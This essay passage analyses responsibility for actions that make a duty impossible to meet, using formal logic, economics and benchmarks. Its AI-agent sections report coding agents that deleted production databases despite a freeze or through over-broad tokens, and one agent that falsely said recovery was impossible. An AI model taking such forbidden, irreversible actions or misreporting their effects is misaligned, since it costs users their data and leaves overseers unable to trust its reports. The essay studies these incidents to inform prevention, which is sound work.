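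This definition is stricter than the passive responsibility of Parker and colleagues, because the alternative must work against anything the others might do, not just what they did. It can therefore leave nobody responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of clemency for a prisoner, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, there is a *responsibility gap*, because neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. According to Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, when everyone has full information, a procedure avoids this gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which at some step one agent can settle the outcome either way.

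The case of the file and the key has the same structure as the clemency case. If the first agent deletes the file on Monday and the second deletes the key on Wednesday, neither could have guaranteed delivery, so neither counts as responsible for the failure. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to fill this gap. If the first agent had kept the file, the second would have been clearly responsible for any failure. The first agent is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They proved that if n agents each act once, in turn, at least one of them is always responsible at some order up to the nth.

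The best-effort test identifies the first agent more directly. Delivery was pending before Monday's deletion because the second agent might keep the key. The deletion made delivery impossible, so the first agent performed a preventing action and anticipates inexcusable responsibility, whether or not anyone else can be responsible later.

Mohsen and Naumov doubt that best effort makes sense when agents act in turn, because it is unclear which single action would count as the best effort. This is a fair objection to definitions that rank single actions, but it seems not to apply to De Giacomo and colleagues, who compare whole strategies and can do so for any number of turns.

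### Knowledge, intention, probability and degree

None of these tests is enough to establish blame. Parker and colleagues go furthest towards including knowledge. In their stronger, "agentive" sense, an agent is actively responsible only if its actions guarantee the outcome in every starting state it considers possible. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy while unsure whether there is a backup. It is actively responsible in the causal sense but not in the agentive one. It is still passively responsible in both, because it knew the deletion might make delivery impossible.

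Parker and colleagues assume that an agent always considers the true state possible, so their model cannot describe an agent that is sincerely certain that a backup exists when it doesn't. De Giacomo and colleagues' tests don't cover this case either, because they assume that the agent knows the environment specification. To judge such an agent, we have to ask how it became so certain and trace any blame to an earlier choice.

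The test does not depend on the agent's intention, so an agent that deletes the file to free space gets the same verdict as one that deletes it to obstruct the audit. Parker and colleagues mention intention as a possible extension, along with probability and degrees of responsibility.

The lack of probabilities matters most for pending histories. Suppose the portal is closed and the agent has to keep the file on one of two disks until it opens. One disk fails 1% of the time and the other 90%. If neither failure rules out the other, both choices are best-effort, so an agent that picks the second disk has an excuse. That excuse is absurd if the agent knew the odds. Aminof and colleagues left out probabilities because they wanted a method for cases where nobody knows them.

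Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, include both probability and **degree**. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time. The second fails to stop 60% of the time. Neither car brakes, and they collide. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash would have been if some of the cars had done what they actually did and the rest had tried their best to avoid it:

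| Cars that still don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| the first only | 0.60 |
| the second only | 0.20 |
| both | 1.00 |

Each car's share is its *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint result. This is the average amount by which its not braking raises the chance of a crash, over the two orders in which the cars can be added. The first car raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.60 if it is added first and from 0.20 to 1.00 if it is added second, so its share is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, since a crash was that likely even if both braked.

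When no chance is involved, this method gives each agent in the auditor's case a share of one half, whether they deleted two copies or a file and its key. The shares don't show that either agent could have saved the delivery in the first case, but neither could have alone in the second. They also shrink as more agents join. If a hundred agents each delete something indispensable, each gets a share of 1%, although any one of them would have made delivery impossible alone. If an agent weighed its share as a penalty against rewards, as in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the penalty might be too small to deter it from joining the other ninety-nine.

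## When preventing one principle is justified by another

An agent that is responsible for a failed delivery may still have been right to cause it. Suppose it deleted the only copy of the auditor's file because a hospital's patient records would not fit on the disk otherwise. It needs a justification, meaning a reason important enough to make the deletion the right choice, rather than an excuse, such as not knowing which portal would be down.

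Botelho and colleagues formalise this with a relation called Although, which they regard as the main contribution of their paper. They based it on Mann and Thompson's Concession relation, which writers signal with words like "although". An observer uses it to record that an action was puzzling and, if possible, what justified it.

### Which actions are puzzling

The shorter version, Although/4, applies when an action lowers a principle's status. It records the action, the state it led to, and the facts that show how well the principle was satisfied before and after. Here are its three axioms without those facts:

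Fulfilled(Pr, S₁) ∧ NextState(S₁, A, S₂) ∧ Not_fulfilled(Pr, S₂) ⇒ Although(Pr, A, S₂)

Indifferent_state(Pr, S₁) ∧ NextState(S₁, A, S₂) ∧ Not_fulfilled(Pr, S₂) ⇒ Although(Pr, A, S₂)

Not_violated(Pr, S₁) ∧ NextState(S₁, A, S₂) ∧ Prevented(Pr, S₂) ⇒ Although(Pr, A, S₂)

NextState(S₁, A, S₂) means that action A led from state S₁ to state S₂. The first axiom covers an action that undoes what a principle demands. The second covers an action that breaks an ordering principle that was not at stake before, and the third covers an action that makes a principle impossible to meet.

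Only the third axiom flags the deletion of a file that the auditor has not yet received. The auditor lacks the file both before and after the deletion, so the deletion undoes nothing, and an observer with only the first two axioms would not find it puzzling.

The third axiom is too broad because it does not require the action to cause the prevention. If the disk fails while the agent is sending an unrelated email, sending the email counts as the puzzling action. Requiring one of the action's effects to do the preventing would fix this.

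### What counts as a justification

The longer version, Although/5, adds a justification. An action that lowered one principle is justified by another principle under four conditions:

1. The other principle is at least as important.
2. It was not fulfilled before the action.
3. The action begins a shortest sequence of actions that fulfils it.
4. The actor actually carried out that sequence.

Botelho and colleagues illustrate how one principle can justify preventing another with the robot that has to stack A on B and B on C, in the run that starts with A on C and B on the table. They rank ordering principles above goals.

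| Move | What it lowers | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| first: A from C onto B | "B on C before A on B", from indifferent to unmet | nothing |
| second: A from B onto the table | the goal "A on B", from fulfilled to unmet | the goal "B on C", two moves away, and the ordering principle, three moves away |

The second move is justified because the robot cannot put B on C while A is on B. Botelho and colleagues call the first move "absolutely misplaced". It achieved "A on B", but a goal ranks too low to justify breaking an ordering principle. The ordering principle can't justify the first move either, because the shortest way to fulfil that principle starts by putting A on the table.

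These two moves illustrate the second and first axioms. The ordinary runs could not test the third axiom because they contain no preventions, and the results reported for the artificial preventions concern other relations. So no reported test shows the observer flagging a preventing action or finding a justification for one.

### Three counterexamples

The researchers chose the order of importance arbitrarily, and the verdict on the robot depends on it. If goals rank above ordering principles, or level with them, the first move is justified too, because it achieves "A on B" in one move, the shortest possible sequence. The second move is still justified by "B on C", so the robot was right both to put A on B and to take it off again. It would still have used four moves where three were enough, but none of them would break the rule.

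The rule can also justify a prevention that the agent could easily have avoided. Suppose the disk is full and the agent has to save the payroll records, which matter as much as the audit. It could make enough room by deleting either the only copy of the auditor's file or an installer that anyone can download again. Both choices begin a shortest sequence, so the rule justifies deleting the auditor's file, even though the agent could have kept it without losing anything.

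The same happens if the auditor's file is the only one large enough. The agent could satisfy both principles in three steps by sending the file, deleting it and then saving the payroll. But deleting the file without sending it and then saving the payroll takes only two steps, so the rule justifies doing that. Botelho and colleagues assume that an actor could have behaved differently if its action did not begin a shortest sequence. That may be true, but an actor whose action did begin one could often have behaved differently too.

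A better rule would justify a preventing action only if no reasonably easy sequence of actions would fulfil the more important principle without making the other impossible to meet. This means comparing what the agent did with what it could have done. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that answers "why" questions by making such comparisons. The method assumes that the agent already satisfies its rules as well as possible, so it is better suited to explaining good decisions than to finding bad ones.

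The repaired rule still fails on the third counterexample. Suppose the agent cannot satisfy both principles itself, but a technician will install a larger disk next week, and the payroll has no deadline. If the auditor's file has a backup, deleting it from the disk is harmless. If it has no backup, deleting it loses the file permanently in order to save the payroll a week earlier. The rule justifies the deletion in both cases because it compares only the importance of the two principles, not what would happen to each if the agent chose the other. It would also justify the deletion if that made ten equally important duties impossible, because the observer compares the payroll with each duty separately.

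### The case for ranking prevention as worse

The third counterexample suggests that preventing a principle should count for more than temporarily failing to meet it. This is easy to defend for a single principle, because an agent who hasn't met it might still do so, while an agent who has prevented it no longer can. Judged by that principle alone, the first agent can't end up worse off.

Economists also argue from the value of waiting for information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). According to Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), they imagined a choice between preserving a redwood forest and logging it, when nobody yet knows how much the forest is worth. Logging is effectively permanent, while preserving the forest leaves both options open. *Quasi-option value*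 is the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible decision.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a two-period example. Keeping a forest for both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if not. Clearing it for farmland after the first period is worth 140. To complete the example with simple numbers, suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200.

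| Decision now | Forest proves valuable | Forest does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear it | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| commit to keeping it | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| wait, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing the forest, and this difference is the quasi-option value. Anyone who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest. If nobody learned anything by waiting, waiting would be worth at most 190, and clearing it immediately would be better.

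The same reasoning applies to an agent that is short of disk space and has heard that the audit may be cancelled. The agent has a good reason to keep the file for another day if the auditor will say tomorrow whether it is cancelled, but needs a different reason to keep the file if no news is coming.

There are few estimates of this value in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, where this value justified more conservation but mattered much less than how one valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to learn for a year before committing was more than 75% of what they would pay on average.

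The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that it favours caution for every kind of information only under a restricted class of preferences. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) describes settings in which information can do harm because beliefs can trigger a permanent collapse. For example, a firm near bankruptcy might fail because its lenders learn how close it is.

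Even where the argument works, it supports only limited extra weight for prevention. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precautionary approach as sacrificing something to keep options open while new information arrives, and that sacrifice can be too large.

### The case against always ranking it as worse

Some permanent losses are trivial. Sunstein's example is losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but no reason for special precautions. Suppose an agent has promised a colleague to keep last year's canteen menus, and deletes them so that a hospital ward can get its patients' allergy records today instead of tomorrow. The agent has made a trivial promise impossible to keep so that a serious duty does not go unmet for a day, which seems clearly right. This is consistent with Botelho and colleagues' scale, which ranks the statuses of a single principle,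 but it counts against a program that treats every prevented principle as worse than every unmet one.

Sunstein also points out that every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time only runs forwards. If you play tennis this afternoon instead of working, you can never work this afternoon. In the same way, an agent that waits until Thursday to send a file can no longer send it on Wednesday. So whether a delay prevents an agent from meeting a principle depends on how we describe the principle. If the auditor only needs the file by Friday, "send it on Wednesday" is the wrong description, and it doesn't matter that the agent can no longer do so.

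Waiting can also cause permanent harm. In climate policy, the OECD chapter notes that money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the effects of warming during a delay may also be irreversible. Delay can do harm even when a duty is eventually met. A nurse who brings a patient's painkillers a day late has still fulfilled a duty to bring them, but nobody can undo the patient's day of pain.

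American courts have dealt with a similar question. Sunstein recounts that some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that they should usually halt the project. They made an exception when halting it would itself do irreparable damage, for instance by blocking a logging road needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and required courts to balance the harms, adding that if environmental damage was likely, the balance would usually favour protection. The same approach seems right for preventing actions, with permanence counting heavily but not deciding every case.

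How much permanence matters also depends on whether anything could replace what is lost. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that the species is unique, although they do not think it is infinitely valuable. Losing an auditor's file matters less if bank statements would prove the same things.

Not every open option is worth protecting for its own sake. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of the kind philosophers who write about the family often appeal to, a child's "right to an open future", and that its justified parts follow from the child's interests or from other rights. Similarly, the reason to keep the auditor's file is that somebody may need it.

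Prevention is worse than a temporary lapse in the same principle, other things being equal, but a serious lapse can be worse than a trivial prevention. The weighted norms of Engesser and Ciabattoni can express this. They note that, whatever the weights, breaking both a primary duty and the secondary duty that its violation triggers is worse than breaking only the first. We can apply the same arithmetic to prevention by giving the duty to deliver a file a weight of 3 and adding a norm against making delivery impossible, with a weight of 2. Late delivery then has a total violation weight of 3 and deleting the only copy has a total of 5, but an agent should still delete the file to avoid breaking a duty with a weight of 10.

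### A rescue robot that checks for prevention

A recent system includes a partial test for prevention. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, but it may come across others on the way. Each victim has a deadline, after which the vehicle can no longer pick them up. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm.

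Two of the designs differ in exactly the relevant way. The "utilitarian-deontic" agent makes a detour to another victim if this raises its utility score and the victim is not in a hazard zone. The "dutiful" agent also requires that it can still save John after the detour. In 1,000 random scenarios where hazards cost no extra time, they did as follows:

| Agent | Saved the assigned victim | Victims saved on average |
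|---|---|---|
| utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | 1.361 |
| dutiful | 81.1% | 1.540 |

Checking for prevention therefore helped the assigned victims without reducing the total number saved. But an "amoral" agent that ignored hazards saved the assigned victim every time, including in the roughly 19% of scenarios where the dutiful agent did not. Distinguishing unmet principles from prevented ones would not settle these cases, because both choices make a principle impossible to meet. Entering a hazard zone even once permanently breaks the ban on entering, and missing the victim's deadline permanently ends the chance of a rescue, so the designer has to decide which principle matters more.

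The dutiful agent's test also checks only what is possible after a detour. Taken literally, it forbids every detour once John is beyond saving, because he can't be saved after any of them. This is probably unintended, since Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that the agent preserves a commitment only while it remains feasible. The definition of a preventing action avoids the problem by comparing what is possible before and after the action. A detour should count against the agent only if John could be saved without it but not with it.

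For everyone except John, the agent relies on its utility score. It gains 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board. It loses 100 for each death, 1 for each unit of time, and further points for exposure to hazards. The agent calculates the score for the moment it would pick up the next victim, so it loses no points for a victim who is still alive then but can no longer be reached in time.

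Suppose John is already on board, and we give the vehicle room for three and remove its limit of one extra rescue. Sheila is 4 units away and has 30 left. Max is 5 units away in the opposite direction and has 6 left.

| First stop | Change in score | Reaches the other victim after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheila | 50 − 4 = 46 | 13 units | Max is lost |
| Max | 50 − 5 = 45 | 14 units | both are saved |

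Going to Sheila first scores slightly higher, although it makes saving Max impossible. If the agent checked for prevention for every victim, it would go to Max first and save both.

But the check should not be an absolute ban. If Sheila also had only 6 units left, going to either person would make it impossible to save the other. An agent that refused every preventing action would go to neither, and both would die.

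## What the distinction changes for artificial agents in use

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes to the live system. Lemkin wrote, in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the agent then told him every version of the database had been destroyed and a *rollback*, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, was impossible, but the rollback worked.

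The agent's report treated an unmet principle as a prevented one. Its first unauthorised command had irreversibly broken the freeze, but the duty to keep Lemkin's data available was only unmet, because a saved version still existed. The agent could probably have found this out. The Stack quoted what appears to be Replit's documentation, according to which a rollback also reverses database changes.

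A false report that data cannot be recovered can become true if people believe it. Suppose a company keeps saved versions for a week, and the owner of a deleted database is told that recovery is impossible. If the owner believes this and does nothing for a week, recovery becomes impossible. The deletion did not make the loss permanent in that case, because the owner still had a week to undo it. The false report would therefore deserve much of the attention that usually goes to the deletion. In Lemkin's case, the agent was at fault for breaking the freeze, but its statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" was wrong.

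In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account is reported in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took about nine seconds and wiped out the production database and the backups on the same volume.

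According to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise, the newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data either. But once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane, the company restored everything within 30 minutes from separate disaster backups, which the deletion had made look unavailable. Railway was therefore able to restore the data even though PocketOS could not. But the disruption lasted about 30 hours, and the restored records came too late for any rental company that had needed them during that time.

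Some losses are permanent. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. This is a single report in the Russian trade press, so it is weaker evidence than the other two cases.

Sometimes we also know what became impossible but not who caused it. In October 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish reality series disappeared weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor", according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). A backup had failed, but the raw footage survived. Prada (2026) reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the premiere had moved to 2027. Whoever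 deleted the edit, TV4 could no longer meet the original premiere date but could still show the series.

### Tests on recent agents

Agents would cause fewer of these losses if they recognised preventing actions before taking them. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this with 60 small puzzles in which even looking at something can prevent success. The agent may read some records and then travel back in time once, usually to make a single change, but whatever it has read stays true.

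In one puzzle, a dance can happen only if a dragon head was on a van that left on Saturday, and the agent can go back and put it there. If the agent first looks at a photo taken after the van left, the photo has a 70% chance of showing the head still in the hall. If it does, the agent can no longer move the head. Looking therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%, which means giving up a guarantee in the terms of De Giacomo and colleagues' tests.

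Three of the five models played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences, but often read the harmful record when it did:

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded (best possible: 91%) | Read it when every record carried a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 1% |

The warning stated only that reading the record could make some changes impossible, and it also appeared on harmless records. A similar sentence in the rules prevented only a third to a half of the harmful reads. After a harmful read ruled out the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it in 39% of cases, but nearly always wrote that it would fail. So these models could work out after the read that the change was impossible, but did not reliably foresee this beforehand. This suggests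 putting a warning next to each dangerous tool instead of relying on a general instruction at the start.

Agents have done badly on ordinary tasks as well as in artificial settings like time travel. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project, and worded each in 32 ways. Some wordings placed the task on a contained system, and others on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the system was described as contained and 64.0% when it was described as shared or production.

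The agents' actions depended much more on whether the instruction identified its target. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe and successful, compared with 8.6% when several objects fitted the description. However, the models were fairly small, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of permanence, because the wordings changed how far a mistake would spread as well as whether anyone could undo it.

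Acting in the wrong order can also close off options. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and refuse or ask a question on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the instructions first would have had no drawback and would have kept the traveller's seat. The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of such cases, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to provide information.

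The newest models do better on at least one kind of test. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named customer's reservation, when two reservations matched the name. When the search results showed one reservation but indicated that there were two, 36 earlier agents acted anyway in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models always looked at the second reservation and then cancelled neither.

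### Learning where the dead ends are

Researchers were trying to teach programs about permanent loss before agents based on language models were common. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward when its actions put states out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

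Here c is the current state, and b is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 (unreachable) to 1. If R can only be 0 or 1, the penalty is the share of states that the action made unreachable.

This measure needs no list of principles, so it can be used when nobody has written one. But because it counts all states equally, it could penalise deleting the only copy of an auditor's file no more than deleting an old canteen menu. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead proposes penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of additional goals. If those goals were the agent's principles, a preventing action could be identified by a drop to zero in the agent's ability to meet one of them.

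Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues applied a related idea to intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021). They defined a *dead end* as a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Using hospital records of patients with sepsis, they trained networks to estimate how likely each treatment was to lead to one. Under their safety rule, if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. They found signs of dead ends in the records, and differences between the treatments patients received and those the rule favoured. Taylor Killian and colleagues (2023) later developed a method that estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of an average. It gave warnings about 10 hours earlier.

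Hospital records show only the treatments that doctors tried, so a condition that looks like a dead end may be one for which nobody gave the right treatment. This kind of error matters less if doctors use the estimate to avoid a dangerous treatment than if they use it to decide that further treatment is pointless. Giving up could then make the prediction come true, as with the false report about the rollback.

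In another line of research, programs learned whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from a 2017 method to one from 2021. The first estimates whether an agent could return to its starting point, and the second predicts which of two observations comes first. If the order is easy to predict, the change is probably hard to reverse. But predicting the order, like the collecting stage of Botelho and colleagues' algorithm, cannot by itself distinguish what never happens from what can't happen.

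### Checking whether an action can be undone

Before each tool call that would change something, Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it. POLAR scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. People write down beforehand which tools reverse which others and how completely.

In tests of six models on simulated customer service in three fields, POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. For one small model handling airline bookings, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but for the strongest model on the same tasks it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One likely reason for the lower scores is that a customer may want something irreversible, and an agent that POLAR stops from doing it fails the customer. POLAR would be more useful if it blocked an irreversible action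 only when the action would make some other principle impossible to meet.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on much more than the tool. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or program doing the restoring already has the authority to do it.
- No outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

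The raters scored 536 tools on a five-level scale and put 115 at the level for effects hardest to undo. The ratings are uncertain. When one rater reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the rest moved towards "harder to undo".

Their experiments also show that undoing an action can do new damage. If an agent edited a file and a colleague then added a paragraph, restoring the version saved before the edit also erased the colleague's paragraph. If the colleague had no other copy, the undo would itself be a preventing action. Merging the two sets of changes kept both when they were in separate paragraphs, and otherwise left the conflict for someone to resolve.

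Being able to undo an action can also make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for reversing their action, and those that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted even though a search result mentioned a second record, and 11 of them told the user about that record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo tool is of little use if nobody learns of a mistake while it can still be reversed.

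Another approach is to require evidence. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents sometimes damaged correct work while trying to fix it. One safeguard blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. This cut damaging corrections by about 72%.

### Who answers for a prevention

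An agent may cause a prevention without being a suitable target for blame. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems cannot be moral agents because they lack mental states, in particular the intentions to act that arise from an agent's freedom. On this view, the Replit agent was only causally responsible for the deletion, and its apology did not shift any blame away from people. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the middle position that a program can be *accountable*, as a source of harm that people should correct or switch off, without being morally responsible. The two views have similar practical consequences because both leave the blame with people.

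But Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no person is to blame either:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. If a machine keeps learning, its makers and operators cannot always do this.
3. So there are actions of such machines for which nobody is responsible.

This gap differs from the one Jiang and Naumov describe, in which nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome. In Matthias's argument, somebody might easily have prevented the harm but could not have known it was coming.

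Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether people are responsible for such machines depends on the arrangements people make, not on the technology alone. Somebody chooses to use an unpredictable machine and decides what it can reach. Anyone could have predicted that a program with permission to delete everything might eventually delete the wrong thing, even though nobody could have predicted that an agent at PocketOS would delete that volume on that day. Foreseeing the general kind of harm seems to be enough for blame if the choice was unreasonable, as when we trace blame to an earlier choice. Matthias's argument is stronger when even the general kind of failure is new, which is no longer true of deleted databases.

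Several parties may then share the responsibility. The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* builds it into a product, the *operator* decides what the product can access, and the *user* gives it tasks. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic was the developer, Cursor was the deployer, and PocketOS was both the operator and the user. People use these terms differently, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists PocketOS as a deployer. Railway had none of these roles, yet it designed the deletion process and held the only backups that could save the data.

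Those involved emphasised different parts of this chain. Leib quotes Crane's complaint that Railway required no confirmation before deleting a production volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, pointed out that the agent had a token with full permissions, but also that it had used an old route that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Both can be right, because several people may each have been able to avoid the same harm.

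### Each person's last chance

To divide the responsibility, an investigator has to establish when the principle could last be met, who could still act then, and what each of them knew. The principle has to be specific. "PocketOS gets its data back" never became impossible, but "rental companies can see their bookings without interruption" did, and these are the chances people had to meet it:

| When | Who could have avoided the interruption, and how | What they knew |
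|---|---|---|
| when PocketOS stored the token | PocketOS, by keeping it away from the agent | Crane wrote that the company did not know the token could delete production volumes |
| before the agent's task | Railway, by delaying deletions on the old route too | it already delayed them elsewhere |
| at the deletion | the agent, by checking what the volume contained | its later message stated that it had guessed |

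The agent had the last chance to prevent the deletion, but it is the one participant that probably cannot be blamed. The deletion took about nine seconds, so no person could realistically have stepped in after it began. People's last chances to prevent it came earlier, when they decided about permissions, delays and confirmations. An investigator who looked only at the final moment would find nobody to hold responsible.

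People can also postpone the last chance to meet a duty. Railway has since extended its delay on deletions, which is 48 hours according to Tom's Hardware, to the route that the agent used. If an agent now deletes a volume by mistake, it remains possible for two days to meet the duty to keep the data. The delay is a drawback when someone wants data gone immediately, but it gives people time to act on what they learn. It also gives them a new responsibility, since someone who sees the mistake on the first day and ignores it until the third has let the last chance pass.

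What each participant knew depends partly on what the tools displayed. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the search returned only the first of two matching reservations and didn't indicate that there was a second. The newest models had never acted when they could see that there were two, but in this test they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. If an agent cancels the wrong reservation in this situation, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the search. If the search listed both and the agent picked one without asking, the people who built and chose the agent bear more of the blame.

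An investigator can distinguish these cases with a complete log. Liu and colleagues studied failures in which the reason to stop became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of them, the reason appeared in a tool's output and the agent continued anyway. The investigator therefore needs the tool outputs as well as the list of actions, and also needs a record of which backups existed and who could restore them.

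An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. The Replit agent attributed its actions to panic, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed. Such statements may be accurate, but in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* agents also confessed to mistakes they had not made. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that reported a database deleted. Trying the rollback takes little effort. Until someone has tried it, an agent's statement that the data is gone for good should not determine how to repair the damage or how to assign blame.
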